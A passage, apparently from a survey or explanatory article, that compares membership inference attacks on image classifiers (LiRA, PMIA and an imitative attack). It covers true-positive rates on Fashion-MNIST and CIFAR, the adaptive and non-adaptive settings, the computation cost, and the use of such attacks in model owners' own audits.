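| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 6.28% | 0.67% | 2.80% |
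| CIFAR-10 | 8.45% | 0.78% | 3.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.62% | 8.56% | 11.5% |

LiRA's true positive rate on CIFAR-10 was nearly 11 times as high in the adaptive setting as in the non-adaptive one. PMIA closes part of this gap, so some of the gap comes from LiRA's crude non-adaptive test rather than the adversary's lack of information.

The comparison is also imperfect because the target models differed. On the two CIFAR datasets, they were trained on 25,000 images in the adaptive setting and 10,000 in the non-adaptive one. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* used the same target models for both versions of LiRA and found a smaller gap on CIFAR-10, with TPRs of 10.3% for the online version and 4.5% for the better offline variant. However, that offline adversary trained its reference models on data that included many of the other targets, so it had more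 information than the batch game allows a non-adaptive adversary.

The order of steps in the batch game also lets an adversary train its own models after it gains access to the target model but before it sees any targets. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains models at this stage to copy the target model's outputs. Ordinary reference models vary for reasons unrelated to the target model, and imitation removes some of that variation. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.001% was more than nine times PMIA's, with 5% of the computation.

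Critics call the adaptive setting unrealistic because the adversary has to train new models for every batch. One run of LiRA on CIFAR-10 can take about six days on a modern graphics processor, according to the same paper. That much computation rules the attack out for someone answering a steady stream of queries, but not for an adversary with one valuable batch of targets. To save computation, many later studies compare their attacks with a version of LiRA that uses 64 or 128 reference models instead of 256, which makes the new attacks look better than they are. An owner who audits its own model has the training data and chooses the targets, so the adaptive setting suits the audit even if the same attack would take too much computation for any outsider.
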